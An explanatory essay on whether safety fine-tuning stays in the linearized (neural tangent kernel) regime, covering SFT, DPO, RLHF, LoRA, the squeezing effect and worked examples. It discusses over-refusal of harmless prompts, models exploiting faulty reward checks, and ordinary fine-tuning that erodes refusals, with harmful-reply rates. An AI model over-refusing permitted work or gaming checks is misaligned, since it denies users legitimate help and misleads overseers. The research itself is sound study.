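# How far the linearized regime predicts the effects of safety fine-tuning

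## What it means for fine-tuning to be linearized

In safety fine-tuning, developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests and to respond in ways people prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its reply to a prompt. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples.

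The linearized regime, also called the lazy or kernel regime, is the range of weight changes over which a neural network's outputs change almost in proportion to the change in its weights. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, so fine-tuning stays in this regime if it moves the weights only a short way. Researchers could then use gradients, the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, to predict the effects of training before it starts, even on prompts unlike any in the training data. In general, though, a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, and the only way to learn what a long training run does is to carry it out.

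A developer who knew that a training run would stay in the linearized regime could check beforehand whether teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve agents would also make it refuse chemistry homework. Whether safety fine-tuning stays in that regime depends partly on the kind of training the developer uses.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model to predict the next token, using example responses as the data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the step that turns a text-completing model into one that answers questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 such examples in 2022, and the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million in 2024.

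Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can do this with SFT or with the preference methods below. A common fault is over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human comparisons between responses. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

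maximize: expected reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model's output probabilities closer to their initial values. The penalty applies to the outputs and does not directly limit how much the weights change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) addresses the same problem without a separate reward model. It takes gradient steps directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

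Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning, so findings about RLVR apply to safety training only by analogy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how RLVR-trained models exploit faulty checks, notes that the KL penalty in RLVR is often small or absent, which weakens the analogy.

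Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weights can move and can be combined with any of these methods. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Developers rarely use one of these methods alone. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, sometimes followed by merging specialist models. A result about one short round of DPO may therefore not hold for the whole sequence, because several small changes to the weights can add up to a large one.

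### The Taylor expansion and the one-step rule

Write f(x; θ) for one output of the model on input x when its weights are θ. For a language model this might be the score of the token "Sorry" as the opening of a reply. These scores, one for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities, are the logits. If θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, the first-order Taylor expansion is

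f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient, a list with one slope for every weight. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding up the results. The expansion leaves out terms in the squares and products of the weight changes, which shrink faster than the changes themselves.

The effect of a single training step follows in two moves. Suppose the developer trains on one example, x′. The loss depends on the weights only through the output f(x′; θ), so by the chain rule its gradient is ℓ′(x′) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), where ℓ′(x′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights against this gradient:

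θ₁ − θ₀ = −η · ℓ′(x′) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Putting that weight change into the Taylor expansion for any other input x gives the one-step rule:

f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −η · NTK(x, x′) · ℓ′(x′)

where NTK(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of two gradients. It measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output on x. Let x′ be a request for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal as the training response, and let x be a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. If the two prompts have similar gradients for the "Sorry" logit, the kernel entry is large and the training step also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless question. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step does not change the "Sorry" logit on the harmless question, to first order. If the entry is negative, the model becomes less likely to refuse that question.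 *Wrong the Same Way* works with a kernel for the log-probabilities of whole responses, and 13% of the entries it uses in its base models are negative.

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so it needs a fuller version of the rule. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into a prediction gap, a similarity and a normalization. The gap is the loss derivative, now one number per token. In SFT it is the difference between the probabilities the model gave and the token it should have produced, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. The similarity is the NTK, now a matrix with a row and a column for every token. The normalization converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average change, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities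 unchanged. Ren applies this decomposition to SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method common in RLVR.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce over-refusal, states the same decomposition, with an error of the order of the learning rate squared, and applies it to the first token of the reply. This simplification works well for refusals, because the first word often determines whether the reply is a refusal, but it is much less suited to behaviour that develops over a long answer.

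Most developers train with the optimizer Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the rule above needs a change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) derives a version for early Adam training that replaces the gradient on the training example with its signs, plus or minus one for each weight. The ordinary NTK is therefore the wrong kernel for forecasting an Adam run, even at the first step. The paper also cites a finding by Littwin and Yang that, when batches are large, no kernel describes Adam training in general, late stages included.

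### Kernel behaviour and feature learning

The one-step rule holds for almost any network if the step is small enough. A claim about a whole training run requires further conditions, and Malladi and colleagues define "kernel behaviour" by two of them. The change in output at each step must match its first-order expansion (linear change), and the gradient of the output must stay about the same as before training (fixed gradients). They then tested for this behaviour on fourteen language tasks.

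Fixed gradients are usually the harder of the two conditions to meet. A developer can make each step as close to linear as desired by lowering the learning rate, but if the gradients change slightly at each step, a thousand small steps can still add up to a nonlinear change. The steps add up to a single linear expansion around the starting weights only if the gradients stay fixed.

In feature learning, training changes the network's internal representations and therefore its gradients. The kernel computed at the start then no longer describes how training on one example affects the network's output on another. Two prompts that were unrelated in the network's representations before training may become closely related.

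Both ideas come from research on networks that start from random weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, though it varies in networks of ordinary width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, then showed that lazy training does not require wide layers. Almost any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because small changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. They also found that image-recognition networks performed worse when made to train lazily, and concluded that lazy training probably does not explain the success of deep learning.

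That conclusion does not carry over directly to fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so the kernel may change less. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the NTK of a language model grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but hardly changes direction, and that the cosine similarity between the kernels before and after can exceed 0.99. If the whole kernel grows by one common factor, the effect is the same as raising the learning rate, and the pattern of influence between examples does not change. But the largest entries dominate the cosine, so a small entry linking a training prompt to a rare, dangerous prompt could change severalfold without noticeably lowering it.

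A developer can also use a penalty to keep a model close to its starting weights during fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, observe that earlier work mostly assumed this closeness. They penalize the squared distance from the starting weights and prove an upper bound on the gap between the real model and its linearized counterpart. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, which is not the usual loss for language models, and too strong a penalty can reduce performance on the task. The penalty also differs from the one in RLHF, which restrains output probabilities on the training prompts.

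### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, a and b, and the output f = a·b is enough to show the difference. The gradient of f is (b, a), and the kernel, which is the gradient's inner product with itself, is a² + b². Suppose training has to raise f by 0.4.

| Starting weights | Output at start | Step in each weight | Predicted output | True output | Kernel before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
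| a = b = 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.40 | 4.41 | 8 → 8.82 |
| a = b = 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.08 → 2.88 |

When a = b = 2, each slope is 2, so raising both weights by 0.1 should add 0.2 twice, taking the output from 4 to 4.4. The actual output is 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41. The linear Taylor expansion leaves out the product of the two steps, which accounts for the error of 0.01. The kernel has grown by about a tenth, and another such step would change the output almost as predicted.

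At the starting point a = b = 0.2, the slopes are ten times smaller, so the same rise needs a step ten times longer. The dropped term is now 1 × 1 = 1, more than twice the change the developer wanted. The kernel grows to 36 times its starting size. Both rows use the same function, and its curvature is the same everywhere.

For squared-error loss, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when the distance to the target, times the curvature, divided by the squared slope, is far below 1. This ratio is 0.4 × 1 / 8 = 0.05 for the large starting weights and 0.4 × 1 / 0.08 = 5 for the small ones. A low ratio is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a high one does not prove that linearization fails. Chizat and colleagues' bound on the gap between real and linearized training also grows with the square of the number of steps, so linearization may be accurate for a short run but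 not for a long one.

Because of this ratio, a small weight change is weak evidence by itself that the linear prediction is accurate. When both weights increase by 0.1 from a = b = 2, the prediction misses about 2% of the true change in output. From a = b = 0.2, the same step raises the output from 0.04 to 0.09, but the predicted output is 0.08, so the prediction misses 20% of the change. Knowing that fine-tuning moved the weights by a small fraction is therefore not enough to determine how curved the function is along the way.

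LoRA has the same form as this example because its update is a product of two trainable factors. One factor starts at zero so that the model is unchanged when training begins. The update BA is linear in the trainable weights while only that factor moves, but not once both have moved. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, LoRA at a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, but low rank does not create kernel behaviour where full fine-tuning lacks it.

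### Forecasts and after-the-fact checks

Writers use "fine-tuning is approximately linear" for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

A first-step forecast predicts the effect of training from the gradient at the starting weights alone. The forecaster computes which way one training step would move an output on a chosen prompt and assumes that the full run moves it the same way, perhaps by a proportional amount.

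A frozen-kernel prediction follows the linearized model to the end of training. The kernel stays at its starting value, but the loss derivatives change as the outputs approach their targets. The result can therefore differ greatly from a scaled-up first step, even when the model is perfectly linear. For squared error, Jacot and colleagues show that the remaining error along each principal component of the kernel decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the component's eigenvalue and t is training time. If two components have the same initial error and eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the first step corrects one ten times as much as the other. By the end of a long run, both errors are near zero and the two total changes are about equal, so scaling up the first step would get their ratio wrong by a factor of about ten.

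Endpoint linearization begins after training has finished. The researcher takes the weight change that real training produced, puts it into the Taylor expansion and compares the result with the real model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named that weight change the task vector: τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀. In these terms the check asks whether

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ

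Passing it is informative about the shape of the function between the two sets of weights, but τ is an outcome of training and can't be known from the starting model alone. The two-weight model shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose it has a second output, g = a, which stands for behaviour on a prompt outside the training data, and f is trained from a = b = 0.2 toward a target of 0.44, this time in many small steps. Both weights rise to about 0.66, where their product reaches the target. The frozen-kernel prediction was that both weights would reach 1.2 and g would rise by 1.0, but g rises by only 0.46. Endpoint linearization of g is still exact, because g is linear in the weights. A researcher who looked only at g would therefore report a perfect linear fit, even though the linear forecast overstated the side effect more than twofold. On f itself, endpoint linearization recovers 0.19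 of the 0.40 rise.

In real networks too, one of these claims can hold while another fails. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on eight image-classification tasks and added the eight task vectors together. The smallest version of the model averaged 48.4% accuracy on the tasks without the summed vectors and 71.4% with them. Putting the same vectors into the Taylor expansion, which is the endpoint check, gave 57.1%. Training the linearized model from the start, which uses the starting kernel throughout, and summing the resulting vectors gave 76.5%. Image classification is very different from refusal training, so these figures are weak evidence about how linear safety training is. They are a good reason to ask which of the three tests the researchers ran for any reported linear fit.

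The tests also differ in difficulty. Chizat and colleagues point out that the real and linearized training paths start out close for models in general, and that laziness is the less expected case where they stay close until training stops. A linearized forecast of the first step is therefore almost guaranteed to be correct, and the more informative test is whether the forecast still holds thousands of steps later.

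### Logits, sampled text and activations

A model's behaviour can change nonlinearly even when its logits change linearly. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, and then usually samples a token from those probabilities. Suppose a model opens its reply with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and training steadily raises the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" from −4 to 4. At gaps of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the probability of "Sorry" is 1.8%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If the model is instead set to always pick the most likely token, it complies until the gap crosses zero and refuses afterwards. An evaluation that counts refusals would then show a sudden change, even though the logits changed steadily.

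Similarly, behaviour can stay almost the same while the gap changes a lot. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 changes the refusal rate by less than two percentage points, though it may matter a good deal to someone trying to argue the model out of refusing. Small changes also add up over long responses, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An increase of 0.01 per token, too small to notice at any single position, makes a particular 500-token response about 150 times more likely.

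Researchers have to choose which model output to linearize, such as the logits or the probabilities. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linearizes the logits, evaluates them at the trained weight change, applies the ordinary softmax, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the fine-tuned model's. Because the softmax is exact, any mismatch comes from the logits. Linearizing the probabilities would be a harsher test and could produce values below zero or above one.

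"Linear" has a separate meaning in research on the inside of language models. A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and researchers have found directions among them that control behaviour, including one for refusal. Adding a vector along the refusal direction while the model runs makes it refuse more without changing its weights. This has no direct bearing on whether the model is linear in its weights. In the two-weight model, an input x produces the activation a·x and the output b·(a·x). The output is exactly proportional to the activation, so adding 1 to the activation always raises the output by b. But the output still depends on the product of a and b, so it is not linear in the two weights together, and the problems described above remain. A model that is linear in its weights can also depend on its inputs as nonlinearly as any other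 network, because its gradients come from the full nonlinear model.

### What strict linearity would imply

Task vectors let a developer put the linear hypothesis into practice. Ilharco and colleagues build an edited model with weights θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the edit. A negative λ subtracts what fine-tuning added, and adding several task vectors together is meant to combine what the model learned in each fine-tuning run. The arithmetic on the weights is exact, but only experiments can show whether behaviour follows it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, cautions that weight space is highly nonlinear and that combined vectors can produce behaviour no linear model predicts.

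If a model's logits were strictly linear in its weights, a developer could use the gradients at the starting weights and the training data to compute fine-tuning's side effects on any prompt before the run. Subtracting a task vector would remove exactly the change in logits it had introduced, even after later training on something else. Adding it to another model fine-tuned from the same starting weights would shift that model's logits by the same amount, whatever else the model had learned.

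## The view that alignment training is a small, nearly linear change

A model trained on a large part of the web has already processed many examples of people declining requests, apologizing and explaining why something is dangerous. On one view, alignment training therefore only needs to make some of the model's existing behaviours more likely and others less likely, which takes only a small change to the weights. Fine-tuning would then stay in the linearized regime, where developers could predict most of the effects they care about from gradients computed beforehand.

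Refusal training needs surprisingly little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper from Huawei, fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models with 7 and 8 billion weights then responded safely to 95% and 93% of the harmful prompts in five benchmarks, and the one with 1.5 billion weights to 72%. A thousand short refusals are unlikely to teach a model what a nerve agent is. More likely, the models could already distinguish many such requests from ordinary ones, and training attached a different response to them.

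This supports only half of the argument, because learning from few examples doesn't prove that the weights moved only a little.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, advises checking that an alignment method at least works in the linearized regime, without assuming that real training is linear. Some intuitions about alignment assume that training builds up structure slowly, which might, for example, let an overseer catch a bad tendency while it is still forming. But in the linearized regime, everything is in some sense present at the start, and training only perturbs it.

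In the same comment, Christiano doubted that the simplification holds in practice, because networks train on many examples relative to their width and benefit from many gradient steps even when the starting weights are well chosen. A method that passes the check would still have to work over long training paths. These doubts concern neural networks in general and apply less to fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining and starts from weights that already work.

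### Tasks that resemble pretraining

Malladi and colleagues proved a formal version of the idea that little has to change. Their theorem depends on how the developer phrases the task. To classify a film review, a developer can attach a new output layer to the model, or add "It was ___." to the review and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. The second method turns classification into filling in a blank, which the model did in pretraining.

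Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if, before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output shrinks to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. In effect, an infinitely wide model would already solve the task perfectly. When the loss derivative is tiny, the weights hardly move, so the gradients barely change. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task then shows both parts of kernel behaviour, linear change and fixed gradients, provided that the outputs of very wide networks stay finite and still respond to training.

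Refusal training fits this definition badly. Suppose a pretrained model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 1.8%. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative for that logit is 0.018 − 1, or about −0.98, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. A prompt describing a cautious assistant might raise the starting probability and make the task more natural. But developers train refusals because the model doesn't already refuse, and the theorem doesn't cover training that has to change the model's most likely reply.

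Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in missing words. The fourteen tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64.

They first tried to solve each task with the starting kernel alone, which amounts to a frozen-kernel prediction. They counted a task as solved if the kernel reached 90% of the performance of real fine-tuning, which it consistently did on 12 tasks. On one sentiment task with 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% and fine-tuning 89.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both sample sizes on 10 tasks, so the exact count depends on how strictly one reads the results.

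Matching the final accuracy doesn't show that real training followed the linear path, so Malladi and colleagues also directly measured the two parts of kernel behaviour, linear change and fixed gradients. Eight tasks passed, but the thresholds were lenient. For linear change, the Taylor expansion at the trained weights had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For example, if refusal training raised a model's refusal rate from 10% to 90%, a linearized model that refused 50% of the time would pass. For fixed gradients, the average relative distance between kernel entries before and after training had to stay below 2.0. If that distance is measured against the starting entry, a typical entry could nearly triple and still count as fixed. Malladi and colleagues said they chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and urged readers to look at the underlying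 numbers.

Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on five tasks. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was little more than a colon. With 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 77.8% on that task, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning. For two of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt put "Maybe" between the sentences, which is often ungrammatical.

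This explanation doesn't account for everything. The kernel did poorly on those same two tasks even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance on them, and it could solve two similar tasks on which the pretrained model was close to chance. If a good starting model made fine-tuning linear, the results should have been the other way round.

A sixth task, sorting news by topic, failed for a different reason. The kernel could solve it, but training with Adam left the linearized regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept the training linear, but the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger. Developers who tune a safety run for the best results may also leave the regime, even when a nearly linear solution exists.

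These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because RoBERTa doesn't write replies and the largest training set had 384 examples. More recent theory removes the assumption that the task is natural. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that a wide enough network with attention layers, the main component of language models, stays close to its linearization around the pretrained weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. They also use the kernel to explain why two to five passes through the data are usually enough.

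On this account, larger models should be easier to linearize if their extra size comes from width. But the proof assumes squared-error loss, a learning rate that shrinks as the network widens, and a nonstandard attention scaling. It first shows that the gradients vary smoothly near random weights, then extends this result to pretrained weights. The extension may be less reliable for a real language model, because pretraining has thoroughly reorganized its representations.

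### A penalty on distance from the starting weights

If fine-tuning doesn't stay close to the starting weights by itself, a developer can enforce it with the penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use, λ/2 times the squared distance moved, where λ sets the strength. They prove that after training for time t,

distance moved ≤ 2 · L · (initial error) · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where L is a limit on how steeply the outputs can change with the weights. Without a penalty, the last factor is simply t, so the limit on the distance grows for as long as training continues. With λ = 1 the factor never exceeds 1.

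This gives a bound on the gap between the real model's outputs and those of a linearized model trained separately, which is the frozen-kernel comparison. The penalty reduces the bound's growth from quadratic to linear in training time, so the bound stays useful for longer, but not indefinitely. Increasing the penalty strength λ has diminishing returns, because part of the bound doesn't depend on λ.

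They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on two tasks, trying eight penalty strengths. The model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical in CoLA, and text as positive or negative in SST-2. The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the real and linearized models.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
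|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4% | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

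A penalty of 10 barely reduced accuracy on either task compared with no penalty, which suggests that good solutions exist close to the starting weights. A penalty of 50 reduced accuracy on CoLA by about five percentage points.

As the penalty gets stronger, the distance moved shrinks steadily, but the gap between the model and its linearization does not. On CoLA, the gap is larger at a penalty of 5 than at 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.1. On SST-2, removing the last bit of penalty increased the distance from 1.59 to 2.52 but reduced the gap from 3.40 to 2.79. The unpenalized model was closer to its linearization than the model with a penalty of 2, which had moved only a sixth as far. On CoLA, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 64% but the gap by only 24%. Staying close to the starting weights helps, but distance alone is a poor measure of how linear a particular run was.

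The output penalty in RLHF is no substitute, because a model can keep the same outputs while its weights move a long way. In the two-weight model with output a·b, moving from a = b = 2 to a = 8, b = 0.5 leaves the output at 4, so the output penalty would be zero even though the kernel grows from 8 to about 64. A second output proportional to a would quadruple. Training need not take this route, but the RLHF penalty alone doesn't rule it out, so Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' guarantee doesn't carry over.

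### Learning dynamics and the stable kernel

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the kernel to models that write text. To find how a training step on an example u changes the log-probabilities on another example o, they multiply the normalization (A), the kernel (K) and the prediction gap (G):

change in log-probabilities on o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

For a written response, the analysis treats the prompt and response together as one example and adds up the effects of all the training tokens. The kernel can therefore describe how training on one response to a prompt affects another response to the same prompt.

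DPO has two such terms, one that pushes the preferred response up and one that pushes the rejected response down, each through its own kernel. Both contain the factor β(1 − a), where a lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the model separates the two responses better than the starting model did. Both pushes therefore weaken as training succeeds.

The formula describes one step. To explain a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on all the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, which they say might be too strong for language models. If the whole kernel grows, fine-tuning can satisfy the weaker assumption and still leave the linearized regime. Evidence for stable relative influence therefore supports predictions about which prompts training will affect most, but not necessarily by how much.

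Ren and Sutherland first checked the assumption on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. After about 30 of 1,000 passes through the data, the size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed roughly the same. Calculating the full kernel of a language model would have taken too much computation, so they estimated a lower limit on its size from the changes in log-probability observed during training. They found the same relative stability in both SFT and DPO. Because this check uses the results of training, it supports the assumption but doesn't show that the influences could have been computed in advance.

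Their main experiments used models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. They then tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and scrambled text.

During SFT, the probability of the trained response rose throughout. Rejected responses and rephrasings, which the models never trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The kernel account explains the reversal. At first, training on one response also raises the probability of similar ones. This effect weakens as the model learns the response and the prediction gap shrinks. Because probabilities must sum to one, the rise of the trained response eventually lowers the probability of the others. A first-step forecast would get the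 direction of the final change wrong for these untrained responses even if the kernel never changed, whereas a frozen-kernel prediction could in principle get it right.

Some side effects lasted. The models became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations. They also found that rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. If refusal training works similarly, it may spread to prompts that merely look like harmful ones.

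### The squeezing effect

Several research groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two. When both become less likely, some other response must gain probability.

Ren and Sutherland trace the gain to the softmax and call it the squeezing effect. Suppose training pushes down one token, which has probability p, with a step of size s. Its logit falls by s(1 − p), and every other token's logit rises by s times its own probability, so the token that was already most likely gets the largest boost. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. When one token dominates, as is common in language models, nearly all the others tend to lose probability.

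In this example, a prediction has four possible tokens and the step size is 1. The developer prefers the token "Sorry", and the rejected token is "Step".

| Token | Before | After pushing "Step" down | After also pushing "Sorry" up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 90% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| "Sorry" | 6% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| "However" | 3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| "Step" | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In the third column, the logit of "Sure" rises by 0.90, that of "Sorry" by 0.06 and that of "However" by 0.03, while that of "Step" falls by 0.99. The probability of "Step" could fall by only one percentage point, but that of "Sure" rises by almost six, most of them from "Sorry" and "However". If both "Step" and "Sure" open harmful answers, an update meant to discourage one harmful answer has made harmful answers more likely overall.

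The linear approximation predicts this strange result. In the example the logits change exactly linearly, as they do when training adjusts only a model's last layer. The probability-weighted average of the logit changes is about 0.80, so by the one-step rule the log-probability of "Sorry" should fall by 0.80 − 0.06, or about 0.74. It actually falls by 0.78. A developer who sees preferred responses becoming less likely during DPO therefore can't conclude that training has left the linearized regime.

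In the last column, however, training pushes "Sorry" up and "Step" down with equal strength at the same prediction, so the side effects on the other logits cancel and "Sorry" becomes more likely. This happens at the first token of two responses to the same prompt. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts from different preceding text, and the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing then dominates, but leave the detailed interaction between the pushes to later work.

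Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this account. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both eventually fell, while the difference between them grew. To find where the probability went, they added up the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position along the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The top-ranked tokens needn't form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift of probability toward them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

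The effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when another model or a person wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore included the rejected responses in SFT, to make them more likely before DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, judges preferred this model's answers 47% of the time over those of a model trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. This change came from a kernel argument, and its success is better evidence for that argument than an explanation made up afterwards would be, though the comparison used a single model with 1.8 billion weights.

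*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later analysis of models that process both images and text, also traces the effect to rejected responses that are already easy for the model to reject. The loss on these pairs is small, but DPO often still pushes the probability of the rejected response down too strongly. On this account, the effect comes from failing to limit this push rather than from preference training itself.

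### Larger models and longer runs

Much of this evidence comes from small classifiers or short training runs, so it may not apply to a modern assistant. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes closest to addressing this concern because it studies refusal training itself. Over several hundred weight updates, it tracked the kernel between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The kernel between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts started high and stayed fairly stable, which would explain why the models learned to refuse both.

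The measurement is limited because the researchers approximated the kernel and reduced each matrix to its overall size, which could hide considerable changes in the entries. They also divided by the kernel of a prompt with itself, which removes any growth the two kernels share. The result supports Ren and Sutherland's assumption of stable relative influence better than it supports a frozen kernel.

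They also lowered the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, by training the model to represent the two differently before refusal training. The 7-billion-weight model then answered 71% of the prompts in a benchmark of 1,319 harmless but harmful-looking prompts, compared with 34% after ordinary refusal training. It responded safely to 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 95%. Adding harmful-looking prompts to the ordinary training data instead raised the share of harmless prompts answered only to 53%. This is good evidence that similarity at the start of refusal training affects how far refusals spread. But the extra stage worked by changing the model's internal representations, so a kernel computed before that stage would have given the wrong forecast.

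This account is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Ren and Sutherland say that their framework doesn't directly apply to RLHF, partly because it assumes fixed training responses. In RLHF the model writes new responses as it learns, so the training data depend on the changes the forecast is meant to predict. Ren later extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the responses change at every iteration and each token has its own effective learning rate. The extension uses a simplified model of the network to derive a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. Nguyen and colleagues tested linearized logits in training at a more realistic scale, but for RLVR and not for safety training.

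## The view that curvature defeats first-order predictions

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model again to adapt it to their own work. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and still curve into a harmful one. On this view, a developer can't expect refusals to survive just because the new task's gradient doesn't overlap with the directions in weight space that matter for refusals. That expectation would be reasonable if training followed the starting gradients all the way.

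### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

The problem they want to explain has been known since 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted the replies to which GPT-4 gave the highest score on a five-point harm scale. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of such replies from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another public instruction set, raised it to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama.

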